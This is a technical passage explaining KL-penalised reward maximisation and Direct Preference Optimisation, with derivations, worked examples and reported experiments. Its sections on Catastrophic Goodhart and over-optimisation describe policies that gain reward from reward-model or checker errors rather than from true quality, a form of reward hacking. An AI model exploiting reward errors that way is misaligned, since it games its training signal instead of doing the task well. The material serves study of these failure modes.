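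A forward KL penalty towards the reference is also different from minimising the forward KL to π*, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood on samples from π*. Drawing those samples takes a lot of compute. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates this minimisation by comparing the policy with a target defined only on the group of responses the policy has just sampled. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective, whose effect the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

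### When the model cannot reach the target

How far a real network is from being "sufficiently flexible" is therefore important. Dymetman argues that the filtered model is often out of reach even for simple checks, because the model would have to coordinate its choices at every token to preserve the right proportions. Memorising one passing response is much easier. For two policies π and π′ with pass rates m and m′,

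J(π′) − J(π) = (m′ − m) − β [KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)].

When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a large loss of diversity. If the filtered model is unavailable, the best available policy may repeat a few safe answers.

To illustrate this, Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the reference passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot remember the first token when it picks the last. With so few sequences, Dymetman could calculate the objective and its gradient exactly:

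| 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. A policy that always copies the previous token passes every time and can still produce three different sequences, but at small β the trained policy concentrates on just one of them. The policy of the same kind that minimises the forward KL, KL(filtered‖π), passes only about 39% of the time, barely more than the reference, so few developers would want it. No choice of divergence can remove this conflict between accuracy and diversity, because the model is too limited.

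Dymetman presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large networks. A policy that could see both earlier tokens, and so could match the filtered model, also collapsed when training started from the reference with a small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so collapse depends on the path of training as well as on the target and the network's limits.

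### When a small KL does not protect against reward errors

The penalty is also meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely at this. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error.

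The result depends on how often the reference produces extreme rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, in the sense that

exp(st) P(U > t) → ∞ for every s > 0.

If the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

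Suppose, for example, that the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference, for t ≥ 1. Rewards above a million then have probability 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this to 10⁻⁴, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions, increases the expected reward by at least 100. Its KL from the reference is about 10⁻⁴ × log(10⁸), or 0.002 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, the same change would give a KL of about 100 nats.

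The policy in this example samples from the reference on 9,999 draws out of 10,000, so it can hardly be more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues show that if V is light-tailed, its expected value under the policy approaches its expected value under the reference as the KL approaches zero. The policy's enormous expected reward then comes from error alone.

The exact solution also requires Z(x), the reference's average of exp(r/β), to be finite. When the reward is heavy-tailed, Z(x) is infinite for every β, so π* does not exist and J has no maximum. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected true value under π* grows without limit as β approaches zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U is continuous. They think V and X are often not independent in practice.

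To see which case applies to real reward models, they used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and hence light-tailed. Scores for random token sequences were harder to classify. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in expected reward, so this was a very poor way to exploit the reward model. These tests cover two fairly small reward models, and they measure the tails of the reward rather than the error.

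A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. For a pass/fail reward, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the pass rate to √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.002 nats can change it by at most about 0.03. But a bounded reward can still be wrong. If a tenth of the reference's passing responses are bad answers that the checker wrongly accepts, they have the same reward as the good ones, so they remain a tenth of the passing responses under π* at every β.

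## The exact solution written token by token

The tilted distribution π* gives a probability to every whole response, but a network outputs one next-token distribution at a time. The chain rule factors π* into next-token probabilities. To find them, we need the total weight of all the continuations that can follow each token, so the calculation starts at the ends of the responses and works backwards.

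### The backward recursion

Let s be a context (the prompt plus the tokens so far), and let sy be the same context with token y added. Suppose the reward is a sum of immediate rewards r(s, y), one per token. Any reward fits this form, because we can put all of it on the end token. Let W(s) be the average of exp(future reward/β) over the reference model's continuations of s. A finished response has W = 1, and for every other context

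W(s) = Σ_y π_ref(y|s) exp(r(s, y)/β) W(sy).

At the prompt, W equals Z(x). The prefix probability of s under π* is a sum over finished responses that share the factors for the tokens already in s, and what remains of the sum is W(s)/Z(x). Dividing the prefix probability of sy by that of s therefore gives

π*(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) exp(r(s, y)/β) W(sy) / W(s).

With V(s) = β log W(s), the same result reads

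q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(sy),

V(s) = β log Σ_y π_ref(y|s) exp(q(s, y)/β),

π*(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) exp([q(s, y) − V(s)]/β).

The score q of a token is its immediate reward plus the log-sum of everything that can follow. This is the soft Bellman equation. In Richard Bellman's original equation, V(s) is the highest available score. The soft version replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum.

In the four-response example with β = 1, we can put the reward of 0.693 on the token "indeed":

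| Context | Token | Reference | Score q | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | 0.600 | log 1.3 = 0.262 | 0.565 |
| Start | No | 0.400 | log 1.5 = 0.405 | 0.435 |
| After Yes | end | 0.700 | 0 | 0.538 |
| After Yes | indeed | 0.300 | 0.693 | 0.462 |
| After No | end | 0.500 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After No | indeed | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.667 |

The continuations of "Yes" have weight 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, and those of "No" have weight 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The probability that the first token is "Yes" falls from 0.600 to 0.6 × 1.3/1.38 = 0.565 because the reward depends only on "indeed", and "No" leads to "indeed" more often. At the start, V is log 1.38 = 0.322, which is the maximum of the objective.

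It is tempting to skip the recursion and reweight only the token that earns the reward. This gives a different distribution:

| Response | π* | Only the second token reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.304 | 0.323 |
| Yes indeed | 0.261 | 0.277 |
| No | 0.145 | 0.133 |
| No indeed | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| First token "Yes" | 0.565 | 0.600 |
| Value of the objective | 0.3221 | 0.3196 |

"Yes indeed" and "No indeed" earn the same reward, so "Yes indeed" should stay 0.9 times as probable as "No indeed". In the last column it is 1.04 times as probable. Normalising after each first token divides by 1.3 in one case and by 1.5 in the other, and the difference between them is lost. (Forbidding non-canonical tokens one step at a time distorts the distribution for the same reason.)

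The loss is tiny here, but it can be large. Suppose one opening of a solution to a mathematics problem leads to a correct answer in 50% of the reference model's continuations, and another opening does so in 1%. With a pass/fail reward and β close to zero, π* multiplies the odds of the first opening relative to the second by about 50, while reweighting only the final token leaves those odds unchanged.

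### The chain rule for KL divergence

The KL penalty also splits into tokens. For two distributions p and q over responses, the log-ratio of sequence probabilities is a sum of token log-ratios, so

KL(p‖q) = E_{y∼p}[Σ_t log(p(y_t|x, y_{<t})/q(y_t|x, y_{<t}))],

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. Take one position and average over y_t first, holding the earlier tokens fixed. The result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions in that context. Averaging over the earlier tokens then gives

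KL(p‖q) = Σ_t E_{y_{<t}∼p}[KL(p(·|x, y_{<t})‖q(·|x, y_{<t}))],

with nothing added after a response has ended. For π* and the reference, the first token contributes 0.0025 nats and the second 0.565 × 0.0575 + 0.435 × 0.0566 = 0.0572, which add up to the 0.060 found earlier.

The prefixes come from p, the first argument. They are drawn from the data for the forward KL, as in teacher forcing, and from the policy for the reverse KL. A policy can therefore lower its KL from the reference by more often reaching contexts where the two differ less, without changing its next-token distribution in any later context. If its second-token distribution differs from the reference only after "Yes", replacing "Yes" with "No" as the first token more often reduces the second-token term of the sum.

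Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, separate these two effects in the gradient. One part comes from the current token's distribution, and the other from the way the current token changes the KL at later positions. They steer a frozen model by adding a vector just before its final layer, and they prove that the second part shrinks with the square of the later vectors' size. Leaving it out is therefore safe near the reference, but the proof gives no such assurance for large changes. (Estimating these terms from samples raises problems of its own.)

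### Next-token models and energy-based models

An energy-based model assigns a score to each whole response, exponentiates it, and divides by a partition function. The energy is the negative of the score. The tilted distribution is an energy-based model with score log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β. It is a base distribution multiplied by an exponential factor, a form that Dai and Du (2026) call a residual energy-based model in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*.

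Blondel and colleagues prove that the recursion is a bijection, meaning that every set of immediate rewards gives exactly one set of next-token scores and the reverse. To go back, we subtract what the recursion added:

r(s, y) = q(s, y) − V(sy).

Every next-token model is the exact solution for some reward, though not necessarily one anyone would want. Computing the rewards along a response from next-token scores takes time proportional to the vocabulary size times the length, while computing next-token scores from rewards takes time exponential in the length. The second computation takes so long because no two histories lead to the same context, so the sums cannot be shared.

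A real network only approximates the right scores. If no logit is wrong by more than ε in any context, then at one position the logits themselves add at most ε to the KL and the softmax denominator at most another ε. By the chain rule for KL, a response of at most T tokens satisfies

KL ≤ 2Tε.

For 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20 nats, which is too loose to guarantee much. It is also far larger than the actual KL when errors are small. Entesari and colleagues show that the KL from a small change in the logits is about half the variance of that change, which here is at most ε²/2 per token, or about 0.05 nats in total. It is harder to keep the error within ε in every context, including those the model almost never reaches. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that, for any given ε, some transformer achieves it, but the transformer's width must grow with the vocabulary, and the theorem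 does not provide a way to train it.

The experiments used problems small enough to list every sequence, either 4,096 sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight or 65,536 sequences of eight tokens from a vocabulary of four. They compared an ordinary next-token transformer with an energy-based one that processes the whole sequence at once. The models had between about 3,600 and 77,000 parameters. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. Their logits agreed only after the conversion, as the theory predicts. When the target put nearly all its probability on one sequence, the distributions still converged but the logits did not, because very different logits can all give a probability close to 1.

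At realistic sizes, energy-based models and next-token models have not been so evenly matched. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) reports pilot experiments in which energy-based models had worse perplexity than comparable next-token models, possibly because they had to be trained with a method that avoids computing the partition function. Residual models built on top of a trained next-token model did slightly better than that model on all three datasets tested.

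### Planning ahead and its computational limits

In their summary for general readers at ICML, Blondel and colleagues conclude that a model which predicts the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response in advance. This is true in the example, where the 0.565 for "Yes" already accounts for what can follow, so the model doesn't need to write out the continuations. But the conclusion depends on perfect prediction. The equivalence holds for unrestricted functions, which could be huge tables with an entry for every context, whereas a real network has to compute V from the prefix.

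Lin and colleagues prove that next-token probabilities can be far harder to compute than the score of a finished response. They take strings that consist of a logical formula followed by bits that set its variables to true or false so that the formula is true. Checking such a string is easy, but predicting the first bit after the formula requires determining whether any solution starts with that bit. Any formula can be altered so that it always has a solution, but has a solution starting with 1 only if the original formula has one. A model with the right next-token probabilities could therefore be used to decide whether any given formula can be made true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

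The theorem applies to any model whose running time and number of parameters grow only polynomially with length, no matter how much it is trained. It assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with a stored, polynomial-sized hint for each input length. Trained weights are such a hint. Most researchers believe the assumption, but it implies that P ≠ NP, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed as unsolved on November 28.

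Lin and colleagues also show that allowing approximate probabilities does not avoid the problem. For some easily scored distributions, no such model can get all the next-token probabilities right to within any constant factor. This is true even of some distributions that give every string a positive probability, so the difficulty does not depend on exact zeros, which a softmax never outputs.

The same difficulty arises with π* when a checker supplies the reward. Suppose the prompt is a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, the reference model chooses each bit by a fair coin toss, and the reward is 1 for the solution and 0 otherwise. The reference model finds the solution with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At β = 0.01, the solution's weight is multiplied by e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³, so π* gives it nearly all the probability. We can write π* in one line and quickly compute any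 response's reward, but sampling from π* would mean solving the formula.

These results concern the worst case as length grows. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough table can store the right answers. Ordinary text may also rarely require solving hard formulas, but Lin and colleagues argue that language contains such problems, since whether one statement follows from another can depend on logic or arithmetic.

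Models can also escape the limit by writing hidden text before the visible answer. Lin and colleagues prove that next-token models that do this can produce exactly the valid strings of any problem in NP. Hidden text after the answer adds no power. When hidden text comes first, the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every hidden text that could have preceded it, which is usually too large to compute. This applies to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering.

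### Reading DPO log-ratios as per-token values

DPO's implicit reward, β log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), is a sum of one log-ratio per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what these terms mean when the policy is optimal. Rearranging the recursion gives

β log(π*(y|s)/π_ref(y|s)) = r(s, y) + V(sy) − V(s).

Reinforcement learning calls the right-hand side an advantage. It measures how much better the prospects are after the token than before it. Over a whole response the V terms telescope, leaving the total reward minus β log Z(x). In the example:

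| Response | First token | Second token | End after "indeed" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.060 | −0.262 | – | −0.322 |
| Yes indeed | −0.060 | 0.431 | 0 | 0.371 |
| No | 0.083 | −0.405 | – | −0.322 |
| No indeed | 0.083 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.371 |

The sums are correct, since each equals the reward minus 0.322, but the individual terms do not show which token the reward came from. "Indeed" has a reward of 0.693 in both responses, but its term is 0.431 in one and 0.288 in the other. The term for "Yes" is negative although its reward is zero.

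The split also depends on the reference model. If the reference added "indeed" after "No" 99% of the time, the log-ratio for "indeed" in that context would drop to 0.005 and the one for "No" would rise to 0.233. "Indeed" would then look almost irrelevant, even though the reward would be the same and would still depend on it.

Judgements about whole responses also can't determine how the reward is divided among tokens. Moving the 0.693 from "indeed" to the end token that follows it changes neither π* nor any comparison between responses. More generally, we can pick any function Φ of the context that is zero once a response has ended, and replace r(s, y) with r(s, y) + Φ(sy) − Φ(s). Over a whole response, the extra terms telescope to −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt x. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent every per-token reward up to a change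 of this kind. This is enough to model preferences, but the log-ratios are only one of infinitely many ways to divide the credit.

A trained model is not exactly π* either, and its training data may not fully determine the split. If every comparison is between "Yes" and "Yes indeed", the log-ratio of the shared first token, "Yes", cancels, so the loss is the same whether the model opens with "Yes" 56% or 99% of the time.

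The evidence that DPO nevertheless learns sensible per-token values is mostly anecdotal. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested a consequence of the theory. If the policy is optimal, the log-probability of a prefix includes V, so searching for probable responses is equivalent to searching for responses with high reward, with a penalty for departing from the reference. Keeping the five most probable prefixes at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the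 win rate, which they attribute to over-optimising an imperfect reward.

Later work gives reasons for caution. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of the log-ratios during training and found that the fifth of tokens with the largest values at earlier points had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a response pair in which a variant of DPO was more precise than DPO in giving high values to the decisive words, such as "descending order". The variant ranked the preferred response higher in 73.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 72.2% for DPO, so two models can be nearly equally good at choosing between responses while dividing the credit among their tokens quite differently.

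## From pairwise preferences to the DPO loss

Comparisons between two responses are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues note, but a comparison doesn't give either response a numerical score. To infer a reward from comparisons, we need an assumption about how preferences depend on reward.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual assumption comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. The probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is

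P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. This is a softmax with two options. Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. In the four-response example, "Yes indeed" has a reward of ln 2 and "Yes" has a reward of 0, so "Yes indeed" wins with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

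Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge scores each response as its reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher score. If the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, with P(noise < t) = exp(−exp(−t)), the formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

Elo ratings, which began in chess and now also rank chatbots, use the same model in different units. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a reward difference of ln 2, which means odds of 2 to 1, corresponds to about 120 points. The model is restrictive because it requires odds to multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1. Real judgements need not follow this rule.

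### Fitting a reward model

Write y_w for the preferred response in a comparison and y_l for the rejected one ("winner" and "loser"). Training a reward model means minimising the negative log-likelihood of the judgements:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the comparisons.

This is logistic regression on the difference between two scores. The network is often a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number.

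Suppose judges compare "Yes indeed" with "Yes" many times, and "Yes indeed" wins two thirds of the time. If d is the difference between the fitted scores, the average loss is

−(2/3) log σ(d) − (1/3) log σ(−d).

Its derivative is σ(d) − 2/3, which is zero at d = ln 2. The fit therefore recovers the true difference. The loss at that point is 0.637 nats rather than zero, because the judges disagree and no model can predict each verdict. (If "Yes indeed" won every time, the best d would be infinite.)

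### Equivalent rewards

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards. If we replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt, f(x) cancels in the difference and every Bradley-Terry probability stays the same. Rewards of 0 and 0.693 fit the data as well as rewards of 10 and 10.693. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't determine whether a good answer to one prompt should get a higher reward than a good answer to another.

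The best policy doesn't depend on f either, because a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels in π*. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Developers who want unique scores can remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one response per prompt.

### The DPO loss in four steps

DPO combines reward fitting and KL-penalised reward maximisation in one stage by writing the reward in terms of the policy.

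1. Take the logarithm of π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x) and solve for the reward:

   r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

2. Insert this into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that y_w beats y_l is σ of

   β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log Z(x).

3. Cancel the two β log Z(x) terms. They are equal because both responses answer the same prompt.

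4. Put the trainable policy π_θ in place of the unknown π*, and take the negative log-likelihood of the judgements:

   L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])].

The intractable partition function cancels, leaving the reward-model loss with the implicit reward β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the score. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy. The same cancellation works for rankings of three or more responses, though Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that few developers use that version. Zeng and colleagues point out that the final substitution drops a constraint, so DPO and reward maximisation may produce different models.

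### Which rewards a policy can express

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not limit the rewards DPO can learn, provided that π_ref gives every response a positive probability and β is positive. Under these conditions, every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is a probability distribution.

Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives the log-ratio for that reward's optimal policy, by the formula in step 1. In the example at β = 1, log Z is 0.322, so rewards of 0 and 0.693 become −0.322 and 0.371. The class contains only one log-ratio reward. If two of them, with distributions π and π′, differ by f(x), then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both distributions sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0.

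If there are infinitely many possible responses, the proof also requires Z(x) to be finite, a condition the theorem omits. The distribution π can be arbitrary, including one that no practical network can represent, as in the earlier example of solving a logical formula.

### The gradient

Let u be the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities drop out when we differentiate u, leaving

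∇L(θ) = −β E[σ(−u) (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

(The appendix to the DPO paper swaps the preferred and rejected responses in this derivation. Its main text and Lambert have the signs right.)

The difference of gradients in the inner brackets sets the direction of the update. A step against ∇L pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one, although in a shared network the two pushes can interfere and both probabilities can fall. The factor σ(−u) sets the size of the push. It is the probability that the model's own implicit rewards give to the opposite verdict:

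| Difference u | Probability given to the actual verdict | Loss | Weight σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight, and pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues compared this with a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) without the weight. The log-probability of a rejected response has no lower limit, so the baseline can keep pushing it down indefinitely. On summarisation, its output degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

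"Ranks wrongly" refers to the implicit reward, not to the probabilities. For the ranking to be correct, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's only has to be higher under the policy than under the reference. In the four-response example at β = 1, even the optimal policy gives "Yes indeed" a lower probability (0.261) than "Yes" (0.304), although "Yes indeed" wins two thirds of comparisons.

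### The four-response example

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference. All log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2 = 0.693 and a weight of 1/2, whatever β is. (The reward of "indeed" is also 0.693, but this is a coincidence of the example.)

Suppose a single comparison prefers "Yes indeed" to "Yes", with β = 1. Both responses start with "Yes", so u depends only on the logits for "indeed" and the end token in the context after "Yes". A gradient step of size 1 on these logits raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. The probability of "indeed" after "Yes" rises from 0.300 to 0.538, u rises from 0 to 1, and the weight falls to 0.269.

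That step overshoots, since π* gives "indeed" a probability of 0.462 in this context. But a third of the comparisons go the other way. Averaged over both verdicts, the upward push on u is proportional to

(2/3) σ(−u) − (1/3) σ(u) = 2/3 − σ(u),

which vanishes at u = ln 2. The log-probabilities of π* give exactly this value:

| | Yes indeed (preferred) | Yes (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
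| log π* | −1.344 | −1.190 | −0.154 |
| log π_ref | −1.715 | −0.868 | −0.847 |
| Log-ratio | 0.371 | −0.322 | 0.693 |

With a smaller β, the policy must move further from the reference model to fit the same preferences. At β = 0.1, reaching u = ln 2 requires a log-ratio difference of 6.93, which multiplies the odds of "Yes indeed" against "Yes" by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, whereas at β = 1 the odds only double.

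### Computing the loss

For each pair, a program needs four numbers: the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference. To compute each one, it appends the response to the prompt, runs the network over the whole sequence, masks out the prompt tokens and sums the log-probabilities of the response tokens. The loss then takes four lines of code. The program subtracts the rejected log-probability from the preferred one for each model, subtracts the reference's difference from the policy's, multiplies by β and applies −log σ.

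A simple implementation keeps both models in memory, but the reference model never changes, so a program can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset once and then unload it. Lambert says this halves peak memory use. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this procedure for both its training and held-out pairs. It also truncates sequences that are too long, which leaves only the log-probability of a prefix. For a run with OLMo 2, the experimenters avoided truncation by keeping only pairs in which both sequences were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

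Ideally, the reference model generates both responses in each pair, but public datasets usually contain responses from other models. If the supervised fine-tuned model that generated them is not available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference and the data.

### The 2023 experiments

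Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was then the standard reinforcement learning method for language models.

The sentiment task was the cleanest test because the true reward was known. A version of GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. Four continuations for each of 25,000 openings gave 150,000 labelled pairs. The researchers measured the reward and the KL divergence from the reference every 100 steps across 22 training runs with different settings. DPO had the highest reward at every KL, even compared with PPO runs that received the classifier's scores directly. Those PPO runs must have fallen short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, and errors in a learned reward model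 can't explain why. Since the two methods share an objective, the result is evidence about optimisation rather than about the objective.

The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, trained on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time at temperature 0, and PPO won 57% at its best temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO won 26%.

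GPT-4's preference between DPO and PPO summaries depended on the prompt. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when it did not, which put PPO ahead. Rafailov and colleagues used the prompt that asked for concision because its results were closer to the human ones.

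The dialogue experiment provides less evidence about reinforcement learning. It used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's set of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the dataset's own preferred responses. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. But the researchers could not get a public PPO model to beat the untuned Pythia, so they used this best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO. In a later comparison on the same dataset, which Zeng and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the rest ties.

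### DPO in open training recipes, 2025–2026

DPO spread quickly after 2023. Lambert lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes it as a typical stage of current training recipes. DPO also takes little compute by the standards of model training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which uses OLMo 3's settings with a shorter maximum sequence length, reports that each run took five hours on six B200 GPUs.

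The most fully documented recipe is that of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers used one pass over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, and a version of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens. Their β of 5 therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used by default. For a response of 500 tokens, it acts like a β of 0.01 in the standard loss. Scores after each stage for the two 32-billion-parameter models (Instruct answers directly, Think reasons at length first) were:

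| Benchmark | Instruct: fine-tuned | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final | Think: fine-tuned | Think: DPO | Think: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
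| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

DPO gave the Instruct model large gains in mathematics, programming and chat. It added less to the Think model, which was already strong after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also generally worked better starting from the DPO model than from the fine-tuned one.

For most of these pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, and nobody checked which was better. SmolLM3's developers independently chose the same pairing. These labels are not random draws from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the derivation does not explain why DPO works here. *Olmo 3* describes the stage as contrastive learning, in which the model learns from the difference between good and bad responses. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's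 responses made the Think model worse, but training on the same responses paired with weaker ones improved it.

The idea comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, who argue that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. In their simplest experiment, they counted the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 per answer to begin with:

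| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards writing three headings, while DPO increased the number far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it contains no target number of headings. Any change that makes three headings more probable relative to two lowers the loss, including a general tendency to add headings.

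The same effect can be useful. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although the preference data for Tülu 3 came from much larger models and cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgements alone.

OLMo 3's developers also found that the size of the gap mattered in their own tests. When they replaced the older models behind their previous preference data with better ones, the average score did not improve (55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data). They suspect that the responses had all become too good to differ much. Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst response raised the average to 57.4. The Qwen3 pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining the two sets gave 60.4. Scores on some benchmarks peaked at around 75,000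 to 100,000 pairs.

Preference pairs generated by a single pair of models may not always be enough. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B underperformed for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. It recommends using a wider range of models, which makes it harder to learn the preference from superficial features alone.

The results of DPO also depend heavily on the learning rate and β. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on OLMo 3's public data with many combinations of the two. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination scored 176 Elo points above the fine-tuned starting point, which means winning 73% of comparisons against it. The worst combination scored about 295 points below the best, leaving the model worse than before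 DPO.

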